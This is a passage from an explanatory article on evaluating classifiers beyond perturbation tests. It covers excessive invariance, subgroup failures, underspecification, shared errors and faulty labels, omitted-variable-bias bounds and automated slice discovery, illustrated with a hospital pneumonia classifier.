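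This approach works only for cues that somebody has thought of. Zech and colleagues' network could recognise a scan's hospital from the image alone, so removing the printed mark may still leave a classifier with other signs of where a scan came from. Testing the classifier on labelled scans from a hospital without the mark can reveal the loss of accuracy even if nobody has guessed the cue.

### Ignoring changes that matter

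Most perturbation tests look for a model that reacts to changes it should ignore. Excessive invariance is the opposite fault, where the right answer changes but the model's answer doesn't. If O(x) is the answer a reliable person would give, the tester is looking for an edited input x′ with

f(x′) = f(x) but O(x′) ≠ O(x).

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that an image classifier can give the same output for images that look different. They used a classifier whose every step can be run backwards. Its final layer contains 1,000 scores, one for each ImageNet class, and many other numbers that don't affect the classification. They combined the scores from one photograph with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to produce an image. The result looked like the second photograph but received exactly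 the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. They also used a gradient search to find the same kind of failure in an ordinary ResNet-152.

A simpler experiment shows that a network can have the fault and still score perfectly. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10, both in 100 dimensions. It was 100% accurate, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer.

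This could happen, for example, if a classifier uses only 20 of the 100 coordinates. The squares of those 20 add up to about 0.2 for a typical point on the inner sphere and about 20 for one on the outer sphere, a difference large enough to separate nearly all random points. But changing only the other 80 coordinates can move a point outwards without affecting the classifier's output.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the usual training objective, which rewards correct predictions of the training labels. Once a few features predict the labels well, using the others does little to reduce the loss. They propose adding a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the numbers the network doesn't use for classification, and training the network to make that classifier fail. The network then has to put the class information into the scores it uses to classify.

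Training a model to resist small perturbations can make excessive invariance worse. In Tramèr and colleagues' digit experiments, models that better resisted ordinary attacks disagreed with people more often about images altered to show a different digit. Even models trained to resist only small changes did worse on these images than undefended models. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) reports the same tendency.

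Perturbation tests miss some systematic errors because a norm doesn't measure whether a change alters what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Making a whole photograph about 5% brighter changes it by a similar amount. A model that ignores every change of that size will call the pineapple a goldfinch, but a test that allows only much smaller changes won't cover the harmless change in lighting.

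A better distance measure would have to place every image of a goldfinch closer to the original goldfinch image than any image of something else. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had such a measure could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

A tester can check for excessive invariance with the smallest edits that should change the answer, such as adding "not" to a sentence. Realistic edits to X-rays are harder to make, but a hospital can use pairs of X-rays from the same patient, taken during pneumonia and after recovery. The tester should report the flip rate for these pairs separately, because a high rate is good here. A program that always answers "no pneumonia" would have a flip rate of zero.

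### Small groups inside a good average

Suppose a hospital tests its classifier on 10,000 scans, 200 of them from children. The classifier reads 93% of the adults' scans correctly but only 50% of the children's. Overall accuracy is (9,114 + 100) / 10,000, or 92.1%, less than one point below the figure for adults. Even if perturbation changed the classifier's answers on a fifth of the children's scans, those changes would add only 0.4 points to the overall flip rate.

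Reporting results separately for children would expose the failure if the sample included enough of them. A random sample of 1,000 scans would contain about 20 from children. If the classifier read 10 of those correctly, its true accuracy on children could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. The hospital should therefore collect extra scans from small groups that matter.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a skin-condition classifier that differed only in the random starting weights of the last training stage, then compared the versions' accuracy on each skin type. Some versions had larger gaps between skin types than others. The variation between versions seemed larger than chance would explain only for type IV, a medium-brown skin (p = 0.03). They tested four skin types, and the chance of getting at least one result that strong by luck is about 11%. They call the finding exploratory.

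A subgroup analysis also requires a record of the characteristic that defines the subgroups. If the hospital doesn't store which machine took each scan, it can't calculate separate results for each machine.

### Equally good models that behave differently

D'Amour and colleagues use the term "underspecification" for a training procedure that can produce many models with the same test accuracy but different behaviour elsewhere. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days a person stays infectious, D. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of

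β − 1/D,

so the early data reveal only this difference. The values β = 0.5 and D = 5 give a growth rate of 0.3 a day, and so do β = 0.4 and D = 10. Both fit the first weeks equally well, but the standard equations then predict that 23% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and 40% in the second.

Image classifiers that perform almost equally well on ordinary photographs can also differ much more on corrupted ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so two of these networks could easily differ by 5 points. Results on different corruptions were only weakly correlated, so a network that did well on one could do badly on another.

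Accuracy on ObjectNet, a natural shift, varied much less with the choice of seed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. But pairs of networks with nearly the same accuracy still gave different answers to 51% of ObjectNet photographs, compared with 16% of ordinary ones.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes ten classifiers of diabetic eye disease that differed only in their random starting weights. Their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the classifiers gave similarly reliable probabilities for images from the familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for images from the new camera.

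A perturbation test can reveal differences in how models behave under a new condition only if its alterations resemble that condition. A hospital, for example, should therefore test the exact model it will use on labelled images from its own equipment. If the supplier retrains the model, even with the same data and settings, the earlier results may no longer apply.

### Shared errors and faulty answer keys

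A hospital without enough doctors to label scans might compare the classifier with other models instead. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each misread 10% of scans as having or not having pneumonia:

| | Majority answer is wrong | Answer is wrong when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Half of each model's errors fall on the same scans | 5.8% | 5.8% |

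In the second case, unanimous answers are about 40 times as likely to be wrong as in the first, but the hospital can't tell the two cases apart without labels.

Evidence on how many errors language models share is mixed. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested everyday reasoning with short stories about people and objects, and found that even odd failures on particular questions recurred across models. On factual questions, Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

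The low figure doesn't mean that the models' errors are independent, because the Llama model is five times larger and could probably answer many of the questions correctly, and two models would rarely give the same wrong fact by chance. A second model can still help detect errors. Tan and colleagues raised the AUC of their Llama 3.1 8B probe on self-consistent errors in science questions from 0.73 to 0.83 by combining it with a probe of a different model processing the same answers.

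Faulty labels create a similar problem, because a model can learn the mistakes in its training labels and then score well on test labels with the same mistakes. Zech and colleagues, for example, used software to produce most of their labels. Suppose such software treats "cannot exclude pneumonia" in a written report as a diagnosis and so mislabels 50 of 1,000 test scans. A classifier that has learned the same mistake might score 92% when its true accuracy is 87%. If it classified those 50 scans correctly instead, its true accuracy would rise to 92% but its score would fall to 87%.

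Perturbing the scans can't reveal systematic errors in the labels, since each altered copy inherits its original's label. To find them, the hospital needs diagnoses that don't depend on the labelling software, such as readings by doctors who have seen neither the labels nor the classifier's answers.

A training objective can be wrong even when every label is correct. Maximising overall accuracy gives a missed pneumonia the same weight as a false alarm, and so does a perturbation test that counts flipped predictions. Independent records of patient outcomes could show that one of these errors does much more harm than the other.

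### Bounding the effect of unmeasured differences

If the second hospital grades disease by a different standard, a tester can directly measure the effect of this concept shift only with labels that follow that standard. Without labels from the new site, a tester can still reason about some unmeasured differences using the method in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026). The method is designed for language models, but its general formula works with any measure of error.

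The usual adjustment, importance weighting, works only if the recorded features capture every relevant difference. In the example of the scanner's mark, suppose the tester records only whether a scan has the mark. None of the second hospital's scans has it, so the adjustment uses the first hospital's 500 unmarked scans. The classifier misread 40 of those, so the tester predicts 92% accuracy, but the true figure is 60%. The prediction is too high because pneumonia is much more common among unmarked scans at the second hospital than at the first, and the adjustment doesn't correct for that.

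Lin and colleagues bound this kind of mistake, called omitted variable bias:

|estimated error − true error| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

The tester can calculate two of these quantities from the recorded data:

- σ measures how much the model's errors vary among cases that look alike in the recorded features. Here it is √(0.08 × 0.92), or 0.27.
- ν is the square root of the average squared weight. Half of the old scans have a weight of 2 and the rest 0, so ν is √2, or 1.41.

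The other three describe the missing information, so the tester has to assume values for them:

- C_Y measures how much of the remaining variation in errors the missing information would explain. Here it is what the lungs show, which explains every error, so C_Y is 1.
- C_D measures how much the missing information would change the weights. Here it is 1.18.
- ρ measures how closely those two effects go together. It is at most 1, and here it is 0.71.

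The product is 0.71 × 1 × 1.18 × 0.27 × 1.41, or 0.32, which is exactly the gap between 92% and 60%. A real tester would not know the last three values and would have to try several:

| Assumed strength of the missing information (ρ × C_Y × C_D) | Lowest accuracy consistent with it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 0.2 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.83 | 60% |

To choose a plausible range, Lin and colleagues suggest hiding features that the tester has and calculating how strong an effect omitting them would have. For example, a hospital could hide the patient's age and assume that whatever it hasn't recorded matters no more than age does, though this isn't guaranteed.

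Lin and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4.1, using well-known competition mathematics problems as the old data and altered versions of them as the new. The standard adjustment overestimated the model's performance, especially when the alterations changed the reasoning a problem required. Assuming that missing information had a stronger influence made the bound consistent with the model's actual performance. But they found the right strength by using the answers to the new problems, so the experiment doesn't show that a tester without labels would have chosen it.

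The bound was also used to train models. Their performance on new data improved as the assumed strength rose, then declined as training became too cautious. The best value was about 0.8 for rating how positive a sentence is and about 0.06 for recognising hate speech, so no single default would suit both tasks.

The bound requires that, with complete information, the relation between a case and the model's error be the same at the old and new sites. It also requires that every kind of case at the new site be possible at the old one. A new hospital with its own grading standard violates the second condition if the standard counts as missing information, because no old case was graded that way. Otherwise, it violates the first. The bound therefore can't replace labels when the grading standard has changed.

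### How far automated discovery has come

As of late 2026, software can propose hidden cues and subgroups on which a model performs badly, even if nobody has named them beforehand. One approach, slice discovery, searches a labelled test set for features shared by the cases the model got wrong. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) lists more than a dozen tools for finding or testing such failures, including AFISP, a 2024 method that finds groups of patients for whom a clinical model performs badly. *CB-SLICE* (2026) reports that its method recovered known failures and found new ones, but the method requires training an additional model that makes its predictions through named concepts.

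Finding a group on which a model performs poorly doesn't necessarily explain why. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that the failures in a group may come from one cue, from several, or from a lack of the evidence the model needs. If a tool showed that a classifier does badly on scans from the night shift, staff would still have to work out whether the cause was the machine, the patients or how the patients were positioned.

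Another approach looks for cues in the model's behaviour or internal activity:

- *SPELUNKA* (2026) examines models that match images with text. It describes images in words and uses a language model to find unexpected features that predict which images the system retrieves. It needs no labelled subgroups or manual inspection.
- *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps the relations between concepts inside an image classifier, then looks for concepts that the classifier relies on but that rarely accompany the object in unbiased data. It gives examples for two ImageNet classes, freight cars and hummingbirds.
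- *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) works on a finished model without its training data or any labels for the suspected cue. It breaks the model's internal activity into concepts, uses gradients to pick out suspicious ones, and suppresses them to see whether the predictions change.

The third method is closest to what a hospital needs, since a hospital usually has a finished classifier and some test scans. Suppressing a concept also tests whether that concept affects the classifier's answers, which a correlation can't establish.

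Any tool that searches through many possible explanations will find some that fit only by chance. If it tries 1,000 descriptions that have nothing to do with the classifier's errors, about 50 will pass a test at the 5% level. *Measurement Under Selection* therefore recommends validating explanations separately from proposing them. If the hospital retests those 50 on fresh scans, only two or three should pass again.

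A high error rate in a group can come from poor grouping, so *GH-ESD* (2025) also requires that errors become more common as cases match an explanation's description more closely. For example, if blurred ribs cause misreadings, the scans with the most blurred ribs should be misread most often.

A doctor still has to decide whether a confirmed cue is legitimate. A classifier may rely on an oxygen tube visible in the scan. The tube is real evidence of how ill the patient is, but relying on it would cause errors at a hospital that uses such tubes more freely. A search for weak groups is also limited by the variety in its test set. If every scan came from one make of scanner, the search can't reveal that the classifier fails on another.
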